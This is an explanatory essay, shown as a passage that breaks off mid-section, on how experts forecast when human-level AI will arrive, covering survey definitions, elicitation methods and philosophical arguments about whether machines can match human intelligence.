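# How experts judge whether and when human-level AI will come when no research route to it is known

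## What are experts being asked when they are asked about human-level AI?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work humans do. Researchers have aimed at it since the field began. The 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Researchers have also polled one another about human-level AI for half a century. In 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, asked sixty-seven computer scientists how many years it would take for computing to show "intelligence at adult human level", as the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Müller and Bostrom sent out their own questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed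 people who publish at the leading AI conferences.

Polls like these produce dates, which are often quoted without the questions. Many of the people who give these dates also say that nobody yet knows how to build human-level AI. It is hard to judge whether such a date deserves any weight without seeing what the pollsters asked, and not all pollsters have asked the same question.

### Possible, buildable, in use

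The question "Will machines match human intelligence?" can be about feasibility in principle, meaning whether physics, logic and the limits of computation permit such a machine. Someone can be completely confident that they do and still expect to wait a thousand years for one. The question can also be about technical feasibility, meaning the date by which somebody could build the machine, whether or not anybody does. Or it can be about use, in which case the answer depends on prices, laws and habits as much as on engineering.

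The gap between building a technology and using it widely can be long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of electricity in American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. The study adds that the same lag need not recur, because software can spread much faster than dynamos did. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

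The AI Impacts surveys are about technical feasibility. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption." They called a single task, such as folding laundry, feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition is stricter than it looks, because a laboratory that could finish within a year must already have a method or be months away from one. The survey applies the definition only to tasks, but if respondents also apply it to human-level AI, their dates for feasibility include a forecast of when someone will have worked out how to build it.

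Careful readers confuse capability with deployment too. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that the AI Impacts estimate for full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the wording of the question excludes deployment. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents misread the question in the same way.

### One name, several machines

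"Human-level" needs a definition as well. Müller and Bostrom expected some experts to resist the phrase, so they coined a blander one, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they might have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do.

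AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but changed its definition. In its surveys, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This replaces "most" with "every" and "as well as" with "better", and adds a condition on cost. The only exemption is for work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this "a very high bar" and notes that it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks.

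AI Impacts asks other respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. On a natural reading, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Respondents nevertheless put FAOL decades later. In the fourth round, they put FAOL at 2098 and HLMI at 2042, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

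Companies mostly speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Caporal, 2026, *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more exact definition. It requires a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Ethan Mollick's definition, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He judges Anthropic's newest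 model "almost" there, and concedes that his definition leaves out most actual jobs. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, neither gave a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out.

Whether a system counts as human-level AI can depend on how the question defines it. Imagine a system with no body that outperforms nine in ten professionals at every kind of desk work and costs twice a human wage. It can plan an electrical circuit, price the job and cite the regulations, but it cannot pull a cable through a wall. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition counts it as AGI, because it leaves out mainly physical work such as an electrician's. The AI Impacts definition of HLMI excludes it, because HLMI covers every task, including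 wiring a house. Müller and Bostrom's definition includes it if it can do most other professions, which again raises the problem of what "most" means.

If the same system also had a robot body that did manual work as well as an ordinary tradesman, but still cost twice the wage, it would comfortably pass Müller and Bostrom's test. It would still fail both AI Impacts definitions, because it would be neither better nor cheaper than the tradesman.

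### What counts as a route

All these definitions concern what the machine can do, and none concerns how anyone would build it. A research route is a line of work whose remaining steps people can name and which would produce human-level AI if they completed it. Between total ignorance of a route and possession of one there is an intermediate state, and a good deal of the argument about AI is over whether the field is in it:

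- Nobody has a method. In the 1830s astronomers had no means whatever of finding out what the stars consist of; spectroscopy, which extracts the answer from starlight, came a generation later.
- There is a candidate method, but people think it will fall short without a breakthrough, meaning a new idea that more effort or computing power on the existing method will not supply. Aircraft engineers of the late 1930s could go on refining the piston engine and the propeller, and had good reason to think that no refinement would carry an aeroplane past the speed of sound.
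- There is a method, and people think it sufficient given more work. The biologists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 could already read short stretches of DNA, and their task was to do so for some three billion letters, faster and more cheaply.

The last two descriptions depend on what people think about a method. People can wrongly think that a method will work or that it won't, and two experts can disagree about which description fits the same method. Experts disagree in roughly this way about AI. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a stark division between those who thought a completely different approach was necessary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who thought their existing line of models was about to rival human intelligence.

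Not knowing a research route makes it harder to predict when something will be achieved than to judge whether it is possible. An astronomer in 1835 could reasonably have believed that people could find out what stars are made of, while having no idea how. Predicting that astronomers would do it by 1860 would have been a much bolder claim.

### How a belief becomes a number

Almost everyone has something like a range of expectations about when human-level AI will arrive, rather than a single date. A person might think that it almost certainly won't arrive next year, may arrive in twenty years, and will probably arrive within the century. A probability distribution expresses these expectations in numbers. In the form that surveys use, it gives the probability that human-level AI will be feasible by each year, so its curve rises over time. Elicitation is the procedure for getting this curve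 from a person, and it usually collects only three points on it.

Survey researchers can ask how likely HLMI is within set periods, such as ten or twenty years (the fixed-years framing), or when its probability will reach set levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). A respondent who already had a probability curve in mind would give answers that fit it under either framing. In practice the fixed-years framing yields later dates, which suggests that many respondents form their estimates as they answer.

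To combine the answers, Müller and Bostrom reported the median (the middle answer) and the mean (the ordinary average) of respondents' 50% years. Suppose five people answer 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2500 (invented answers). The mean is 2136 because of the one very late answer, but the median is 2045 however late that answer is. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only be late ones.

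Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points, average the curves, and take as their headline year the one at which the average crosses 50%. This year may differ from the one that the middle respondent named. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

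Most of these figures are also conditional on a stated assumption. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts attaches the same condition to its HLMI question, so a respondent who expects a nuclear war in 2035 should ignore that possibility. Several questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* assume much more. They open with "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point" and then ask what would follow.

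For dates, the assumption that matters most is feasibility itself. If human-level AI is impossible, nobody will be able to build it by any date. The probability of having it by some year T therefore splits into two factors:

P(by year T) = P(feasible) × P(by T, given feasible)

"Feasible" here means feasible in principle, and "by T" means technically feasible by year T. Suppose someone is 90% sure that human-level AI is feasible and thinks that, if it is, there is a 40% chance it will come by 2050. Her overall probability for 2050 is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. The table extends the example to other years and adds a second person, who agrees with her about the timing but is only 60% sure of feasibility. All the numbers are invented.

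| Year T | P(by T, given feasible) | P(by T) if P(feasible) is 90% | P(by T) if P(feasible) is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 2050 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 2075 | 70% | 63% | 42% |
| 2100 | 85% | 76.5% | 51% |

Doubt about feasibility delays the year in which someone reaches 50%, slightly if the doubt is small and by decades if it is large. If we interpolate linearly between the rows, someone certain of feasibility reaches 50% in about 2058, someone who puts feasibility at 90% in about 2063, and someone who puts it at 60% in about 2097. Someone who puts it at 45% never reaches 50%, and would have to answer "never" if a pollster asked for the year of even odds, despite thinking that human-level AI may very well be possible.

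Müller and Bostrom provided a "never" box beside each of the three probabilities but excluded those answers from their averages, so each average describes only the respondents who expected that probability to be reached. The gamma curves in the AI Impacts surveys have a related limitation. They always climb to 100% eventually, so they can represent a respondent's suspicion that human-level AI is impossible only as a long tail of very late dates.

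The Forecasting Research Institute comes nearest to asking for the two factors separately. Its panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists (the median expert gave 80%), and then the year this would happen, if it does (median 2050). Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so quoting 2050 as the date of even odds ignores the first factor. The 40% figure is rough because the two medians may come from different experts. The first factor is also narrower than feasibility in principle, since it covers only arrival and recognition within the century.

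Neither factor refers to a method, so a respondent can fill in both without having one. This is unsurprising for the first factor, as the astronomer's case suggests. It is harder to explain for the second, because the obvious way to estimate how long a job will take is to list what remains to be done. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire illustrates the difficulty. They first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and in the next question they asked for the years. About a third of respondents had answered the first question by ticking "Other method(s) currently completely unknown", perhaps among other boxes.

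*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian site Playtech, reports the same combination in a small poll of 103 AI researchers from October 2026. In that poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already exists or is at most five years away. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must have given both answers, which suggests that some researchers put dates on AGI, even very near ones, while saying that they don't know how to build it.

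## Do experts who think it possible say how it will be done?

Few pollsters have asked the same people whether human-level AI can be built, when, and how, though all three answers are needed to learn whether those who expect it have a method in mind. Müller and Bostrom did, and so did Cybernews, an online news outlet, in its October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. Earlier pollsters mostly asked for dates, so the evidence of what their respondents thought about methods, if any, comes from related questions and from what leading researchers were saying in the same years.

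### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, describes the people in his poll as British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He gives almost no other detail, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe the respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London. This looks like a mistake, since Michie's article grew out of lectures there but does not say that he polled the audience.

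His graph has five points for when computing will reach adult human level. Müller and Bostrom reprint their values under the heading "Percentage", although these add up to only 62.

| Years until adult human level | Figure as reprinted | Share of 62, if the figures are numbers of people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

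The figures are almost certainly numbers of people. If they were percentages, 38% of the respondents would be missing, and a reader might easily mistake them for sceptics who thought it would never happen. The figures also don't work as rounded percentages. If all 67 people answered, 17% would be impossible, because eleven people are 16.4% and twelve are 17.9%. If fewer answered, 1% would be impossible, because one person would round to at least 2%.

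Müller and Bostrom read the figures off a graph, where a one-point error is easy to make, so the rounding does not prove the case. But AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents, which is close to 62. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that the majority expected to wait fifty years or more, which fits 44 people out of 62 but not 44% of a sample.

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, and 18 of the 62 respondents expected human-level machines by 1992. AI Impacts suggests that, with so few options to choose from, people who thought it would take thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

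Michie reports no question about how anyone would build such a machine. The nearest thing was a question about when studies of the brain would contribute to machine intelligence. He did have a list of steps of his own, though it stopped well short of human level. He wanted a laboratory "working model" of an integrated cognitive system, and he set seven requirements for it:

- It forms an internal representation of its surroundings.
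- It makes plans with that representation.
- It looks for further information where a plan depends on it.
- It recovers when a plan fails.
- It copes with complicated and disorderly surroundings.
- It accepts new goals and works out its own approach to them.
- It draws general lessons from its past successes and failures.

Michie thought that each of these abilities already existed in some experimental program. The last, which he called inductive generalization, was the least understood, and he considered it central to intelligence. A primitive model with all seven nevertheless seemed to him "not very far off". When people knew what a machine had to do, they could plan in years. The designers of robot vehicles for exploring Mars, for example, expected to need a ten-year research programme first. Michie gave no estimate of the lag between a primitive working model and near-human performance,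 calling it "a topic for separate consideration".

So Michie could name steps towards a primitive model but none from there to a human mind. He wrote that an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress was "lacking at present", and that all anyone could do, as he had in his poll, was record "samples of subjective opinion".

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, also did not know how to build human-level AI. In 1972 he thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way, but he declined to say when. He thought the field still lacked fundamental discoveries and had probably not even identified the fundamental problems, so it might take five years or five hundred. In 1974 he still held that nobody could estimate how far off such programs were until conceptual breakthroughs had shown which programs to write.

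McCarthy's range is so wide that it rules out almost nothing, which is roughly what one would expect from someone who thinks human-level AI is possible but doesn't know how to build it. More than half of the people who answered Michie's poll chose a definite number of years, although as far as anyone knows they had made none of the discoveries McCarthy was waiting for.

### "Never" at Dartmouth

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College, AI@50, marked fifty years since the summer project there. The audience included every living participant in that project, many other prominent researchers, a few theoreticians, and graduate students funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. They answered multiple-choice questions. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three of the questions. The table groups the answers into longer periods.

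| | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's mental steps well enough to create a simulation of human thought | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 123 | 89 | 110 |
| Within 50 years, or already | 19% | 49% | 46% |
| Later | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |

The organisers came closest to asking about a research route in the two questions about the brain, and the voters were much more hopeful about those than about human-level AI itself. Nearly half expected people to understand the brain well enough within fifty years to simulate human thought, but fewer than one in five expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence by then.

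Some voters probably thought that people would one day understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. If the 110 people who voted on the brain's architecture were all among the 123 who voted on machines, then 13 people skipped the architecture question. Of the 50 who said "never" about machines, at most 13 skipped the architecture question and at most 15 answered "never" to it. That leaves at least 22 who held both views.

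These 22 were not necessarily confused, because "every other aspect of human intelligence" covers more than thought, and anyone who wanted to exempt a single aspect, such as a sense of humour, had to answer "never". More demanding goals produce more "never" answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid for, and received 164 complete replies. They counted any forecast of more than 5,000 years as "never". Five people gave such a forecast for half of all tasks, and fifteen for 99% of them.

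Strong wording can also make people look more sceptical than they are. In a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) reported, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question included no date. A researcher who thinks AGI is possible could still reject "inevitably", because funding might run out or governments might ban the work. So the 24% probably overstates the share who think AGI is impossible, and the 41% at Dartmouth is a poor measure of that share too.

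### Polls among the committed

The next polls went to people who already thought human-level AI was worth their time. At a 2009 conference on AGI, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave paper questionnaires to 21 participants, who answered under their own names. Müller and Bostrom report that respondents put even odds on AI passing a nine-year-old's school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a written conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

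Each stage in this sequence describes what a machine would be able to do but leaves out what somebody would have to invent to get it there. An expert can therefore expect the stages to come in this order without knowing a research route to them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that 18 of the 21 also answered follow-up questions by email. The pollsters concluded that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the fairly near term, but each respondent was nearly 5% of the sample. Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at another conference, whose audience overlapped considerably with the first. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists 2075 as the year by which the first group gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving and 2150 for the second, a gap of 75 years between two small groups of largely like-minded people.

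The American funder Coefficient Giving complains that most such surveys mainly polled either people who were not AI scientists or researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI. Those in the second group are the most likely to have a method in mind, because they are trying to build human-level AI, but they are also the most likely to overrate that method.

### Seventeen boxes and three dates

Müller and Bostrom tried to reach people outside this circle. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. A few people belonged to more than one group, and their replies count once in each.

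| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
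| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI enthusiasts supplied 42% of the replies and gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but it was only eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' medians. The first group consisted mostly of theorists, many of them critical of claims of easy progress in AI, and their median was within two years of that of the most cited authors.

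The strongest sceptics may not have answered the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered, and got three more replies. These gave no sign that the majority who did not answer expected HLMI later than those who did, but three replies are weak evidence.

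Müller and Bostrom asked about methods first for two reasons. They hoped respondents would make better predictions if they had to think about what HLMI would involve before naming a year. They also wanted to see whether a preference for some approach went with particular dates, for instance whether people who thought a machine needs a body expected a longer wait. Everybody got the questions in the same order, so nobody can tell whether asking about methods first changed the dates they gave.

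Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked from a list of those that "might contribute the most" to HLMI.

| Approach | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several cognitive abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
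| Methods that nobody knows yet ("currently completely unknown") | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Methods modelled on evolution | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| "No method will ever contribute to this aim" | 17.8% |
| Swarms of simple agents | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
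| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

No more than half of the respondents chose any one approach. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's leading systems, came fourth, fifth and sixth. The shares add up to about 470%, so the average respondent chose nearly five approaches. Someone who chooses five is naming promising ingredients, but may not know how to combine them or which others are needed.

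The groups chose much the same approaches, except for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a copy of it as software. In the AGI group 46% chose it, but none of the most cited authors did. It is perhaps the easiest approach on the list to break down into steps.

The 32.5% who chose completely unknown methods could also tick neural networks or any other option, and many probably did, so they did not necessarily think the field had nothing to offer. Someone who ticked both presumably expected existing work to contribute a good deal and an undiscovered idea to supply something important. The other two-thirds did not place unknown methods among the largest contributors, but that does not mean they claimed to know a route.

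### Dates from people who said the method was unknown

Most of the people who ticked "unknown" also gave dates. The percentages for methods correspond to 169 replies, so about 55 respondents ticked "unknown". Only 7 respondents (4.1%) ticked "never" for the 50% year. Even if all seven were among the 55, at least 48 of the 55 must have named a year, unless they left the question blank. Müller and Bostrom do not report the number of blanks. Each blank would lower the minimum by one, so at least one person gave both answers unless 48 or more left the question blank.

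The "never" boxes also show how widely respondents believed HLMI was feasible. Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, and 28 (16.5%) ticked it for a 90% chance. Ticking "never" for 90% expresses fairly mild doubt, since it means only that the respondent sees a more than one in ten chance that HLMI will never arrive. Blanks aside, everyone else named a year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. So more than four in five were at least 90% sure that it would come eventually, though a third had just said on the same form that an unknown method might be among the chief contributors.

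The option "No method will ever contribute to this aim", which 30 people (17.8%) ticked, is harder to make sense of. Anyone who meant it literally should have answered "never" for all three probabilities, but at most 7 people did so for 50%. Unless some left the question blank, at least 23 of the 30 must therefore have named a year by which HLMI was as likely as not, and at least 28 must have named a year for the 10% probability.

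There are several ways to explain such answers:

- Respondents may have read "no method" as "no single method", which is a perfectly sensible opinion and goes well with any date.
- They may have used the box to express general scepticism, and then softened when they came to the numbers. The 28 who ticked "never" for 90% may overlap heavily with the 30.
- They may have clicked carelessly. The form was short, and it allowed people to tick "no method" alongside any of the methods.
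- They may have left the dates blank, although someone who thinks HLMI impossible had a "never" box to express exactly that.

The first explanation is the most charitable, and it would mean the dates are still usable. But it would also mean that about 14% of respondents understood an apparently simple sentence differently than intended, and they may not have read "currently completely unknown" any more carefully. The 32.5% is best taken as rough evidence that many respondents thought a new idea would be needed, not as a measurement of how many.

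Müller and Bostrom report no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Apparently, people who thought human-level AI would need an unknown method did not expect it to take noticeably longer. This is surprising if the dates came from thinking about methods, because someone who believes a necessary method has yet to be invented should give a different date from someone who believes the methods already exist.

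The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dates were so scattered. The standard deviation of the 50% years, a measure of their spread, was 153 years. Suppose one compares the average year of the 55 who ticked "unknown" with that of the 114 who did not. The standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically shift the gap between two such averages, is

153 × √(1/55 + 1/114) ≈ 25 years

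The gap would have to be about 50 years to stand out clearly from chance. If people who expected an unknown method had typically given dates twenty years later than the others, a comparison of averages would probably have missed the difference. A comparison of medians might have found it, because medians don't depend on how extreme the latest answers are. Müller and Bostrom do not say which they used.

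### A breakthrough within five years

Cybernews asked more directly whether present methods are enough for AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech gives the results as percentages, and the counts here are calculated from them. Of the 103 researchers, 20 thought present methods were sufficient, 27 thought they might be, and 54 said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Only 4 said nobody can build AGI. On timing, 23 said AGI already exists, 25 expected it within two years, and 20 expected it in three to five years, so 68 in total put it no more than five years away.

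At least 19 people gave both answers (68 + 54 − 103 = 19), which is the 18% mentioned earlier, and as many as 54 could have. If the two answers were unrelated, about 36 people would have given both.

What the nineteen had in mind is less clear. They could all be among the 23 who said that AGI already exists. Saying that it also still needs a breakthrough would then be either a slip or a sign that they had a less capable machine in mind for one question than for the other. If none of them gave both answers, all nineteen must have expected someone to make a fundamental breakthrough and turn it into AGI within five years. The published totals are compatible with either case and with any mixture of the two.

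This poll is weak evidence. Cybernews ran it online over nine days among people who had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that were not peer-reviewed, and their fields ranged from planning to AI alignment. Playtech does not say how Cybernews found them or how many declined. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points on each share. If both shares were ten points lower among AI researchers in general, they would add up to less than 100%, and the two groups would not have to overlap. But the answer about methods has some support from a larger survey, reported by TechSpot, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

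### Guesses, or evidence of another kind

All these dates could be guesses. Michie practically said so of his own poll, and parts of the later polls also look like guesswork, since people who had just ticked "no method will ever contribute" went on to name a year. The medians are also suspiciously round. Gruetzemacher and colleagues got median waits of 10, 25 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks, and 30, 50 and 100 years for a single, broadly capable system that could do 99%. People who had estimated the length of each remaining step and added them up would probably not arrive at round numbers so often. Rounding alone doesn't show ignorance, though, since people round careful estimates too.

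Müller and Bostrom mention a harsher version of the charge, that predictions of human-level AI cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever anyone asks. Their own respondents came close, with a median wait of 27 or 28 years, but other polls do not fit this pattern. The median wait was fifty years in 1972, more than fifty at Dartmouth in 2006 (counting "never" as the latest answer), about thirty and forty years in the two small polls that followed, and three to five years in the Cybernews poll. The samples and definitions differ too much for these figures to show how opinion changed, but they do show that respondents did not always give about the same number.

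The other reading is that people can have evidence about when human-level AI will come without knowing how it will be built. A publisher whose novelist has delivered four books at three-year intervals can reasonably expect the fifth in about three more years without knowing its plot. AI researchers might reason similarly from how fast their field has solved earlier problems. They could then give a date without knowing the method, and there would be no reason to expect people who favoured different methods to give very different dates. The weak point of the comparison is that the publisher has four books of the same kind to go by, whereas nobody has yet built a human-level AI.

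The width of the forecasts should decide between the readings. McCarthy had no route and claimed no other evidence, and he allowed for anything from five years to five hundred. The median answers to Müller and Bostrom put 80% of the probability between 2022 and 2075, though these are medians across respondents, so no single person need have given that range. A 53-year span is too narrow for people who don't know. If the 55 who expected unknown methods gave ranges about as narrow as everyone else's, which the lack of a correlation suggests but doesn't prove, they either had good evidence of some other kind or were overconfident.

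The polls cannot distinguish an informed estimate from a hunch, because respondents give both as a year and a probability. Müller and Bostrom also gave respondents a comment box, where they could have explained their answers. A number of them wrote about how hard it is to formulate good questions, and far fewer about how hard it is to predict.

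## What reasons are there to think it possible without knowing how?

The polls recorded few of their respondents' reasons, but philosophers and computer scientists have published their own. They argue from the human brain itself, the prospect of copying it, and the fact that evolution produced it. Critics reply that no computer could match a human mind, or that people could never build one that did. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) sets out such arguments as premises and conclusions, so that readers can see what a critic has to deny and what else the critic would then have to accept.

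### From a brain to a computer

The shortest argument runs:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The human brain produces human intelligence.
3. So at least one kind of physical system can produce human intelligence.

This proves less than people sometimes think. It vouches only for brains, and parents already make those. Getting from there to human-level AI takes further claims:

- A computer can do what the brain does. The usual ground for this is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, can compute anything that any physical system computes.
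- A real computer can do it in a reasonable time. The Church-Turing thesis is no help here, because a Turing machine can take as long as it likes. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, rely on the thesis and concede this point.
- People can find the right program, or some other way to make the machine. A program might be small enough to run on an ordinary computer and still be one that nobody ever writes.

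Feasibility in principle does not depend on anyone ever finding the program.

Some people reject the premise that the brain is a purely physical system. Descartes, for example, held that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. If he was right, engineers might have no way to reproduce that mind. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects human behaviour in a way a machine could not copy. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

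John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a machine could behave just like a person without understanding anything. This matters much less for the forecasts than for whether the machine has a mind, because the pollsters all define human-level AI by what a machine can do.

### Could a brain do something that no computer can?

Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, thought that much human expertise is tacit. A cyclist keeps her balance without consulting rules and could not write the rules down if asked. If expertise in general is like this, a program made of explicit rules will never capture it.

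This was a serious objection to the AI of Dreyfus's day, when many programs consisted of explicit rules. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism, so long as it did not work by following rules about symbols. It might work like a neural network, whose skills are stored in the strengths of its many connections. Computers can run neural networks, so Dreyfus's objection counts against building human-level AI from explicit rules but leaves other ways open.

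J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's rules out every program. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) restates his argument in order to oppose it. In outline, it goes:

1. Take any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof that never leads to a contradiction) that covers simple arithmetic. Some sentence amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in the system", and the system cannot prove it.
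2. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
3. Every machine is a concrete instance of some formal system.
4. So for any machine, a mathematician can see a truth that the machine cannot prove, and no machine is the equal of a human mind.

The problem is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. The sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and a system rich enough to match a human mathematician would be far too complicated for anyone to check for consistency. The mathematician does know that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too.

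Roger Penrose tried to close this gap. Suppose a mathematician learns that a certain system captures all her methods of proof. Because she trusts those methods, she must think the system is consistent. She can then see a truth that the system cannot prove, which contradicts the assumption that it captures all her methods. At most, this shows that if she is such a system, she cannot know for certain which one. The argument also assumes that her methods are consistent, which they may not be, since mathematicians make mistakes.

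Penrose believes the brain is a physical system that exploits quantum processes no ordinary computer can imitate. Chalmers replies that even if he is right, engineers could build a device that exploits the same processes. It would not be a computer in the usual sense, but would still be an artificial system with human intelligence.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object on different grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that a computer could run. The weather is a familiar example, because small errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is useless.

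Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the brain probably behaves chaotically in this way, since even three connected neurons can. A software copy of a brain would therefore drift away from the original. But brains work despite a good deal of random noise, so a copy whose errors were smaller than that noise would do something the original might well have done. A weather model that cannot predict whether it will rain in Oslo a month from today can still produce realistic Norwegian weather, and human-level AI only has to be realistic in this sense.

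This answers the worry about chaos, though not the broader claim that no adequate model of the brain is possible. Even if that claim is true, it rules out human-level AI only if a machine has to model a brain to match one. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling a brain, although chess is a far narrower task.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers's emulation argument tries to get from the brain to a machine without any theory of intelligence:

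1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" to mean software that produces the right behaviour by reproducing a system's inner workings at some level of detail, rather than only imitating its outward behaviour. To emulate a particular brain, people would need a database of its parts and their connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They wouldn't need to know why a part is structured as it is or how the whole brain produces intelligence, just as someone copying out a novel doesn't need to be able to read the language it is written in.

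But she needs to know which marks on the page matter. If she doesn't know the script, she may not know whether the thickness of a stroke changes a word's meaning. Sandberg and Bostrom regard the question of which details of a brain matter as crucial. Recording which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, might be enough. The chemistry inside each cell might also have to be recorded, which would make every part of the work harder.

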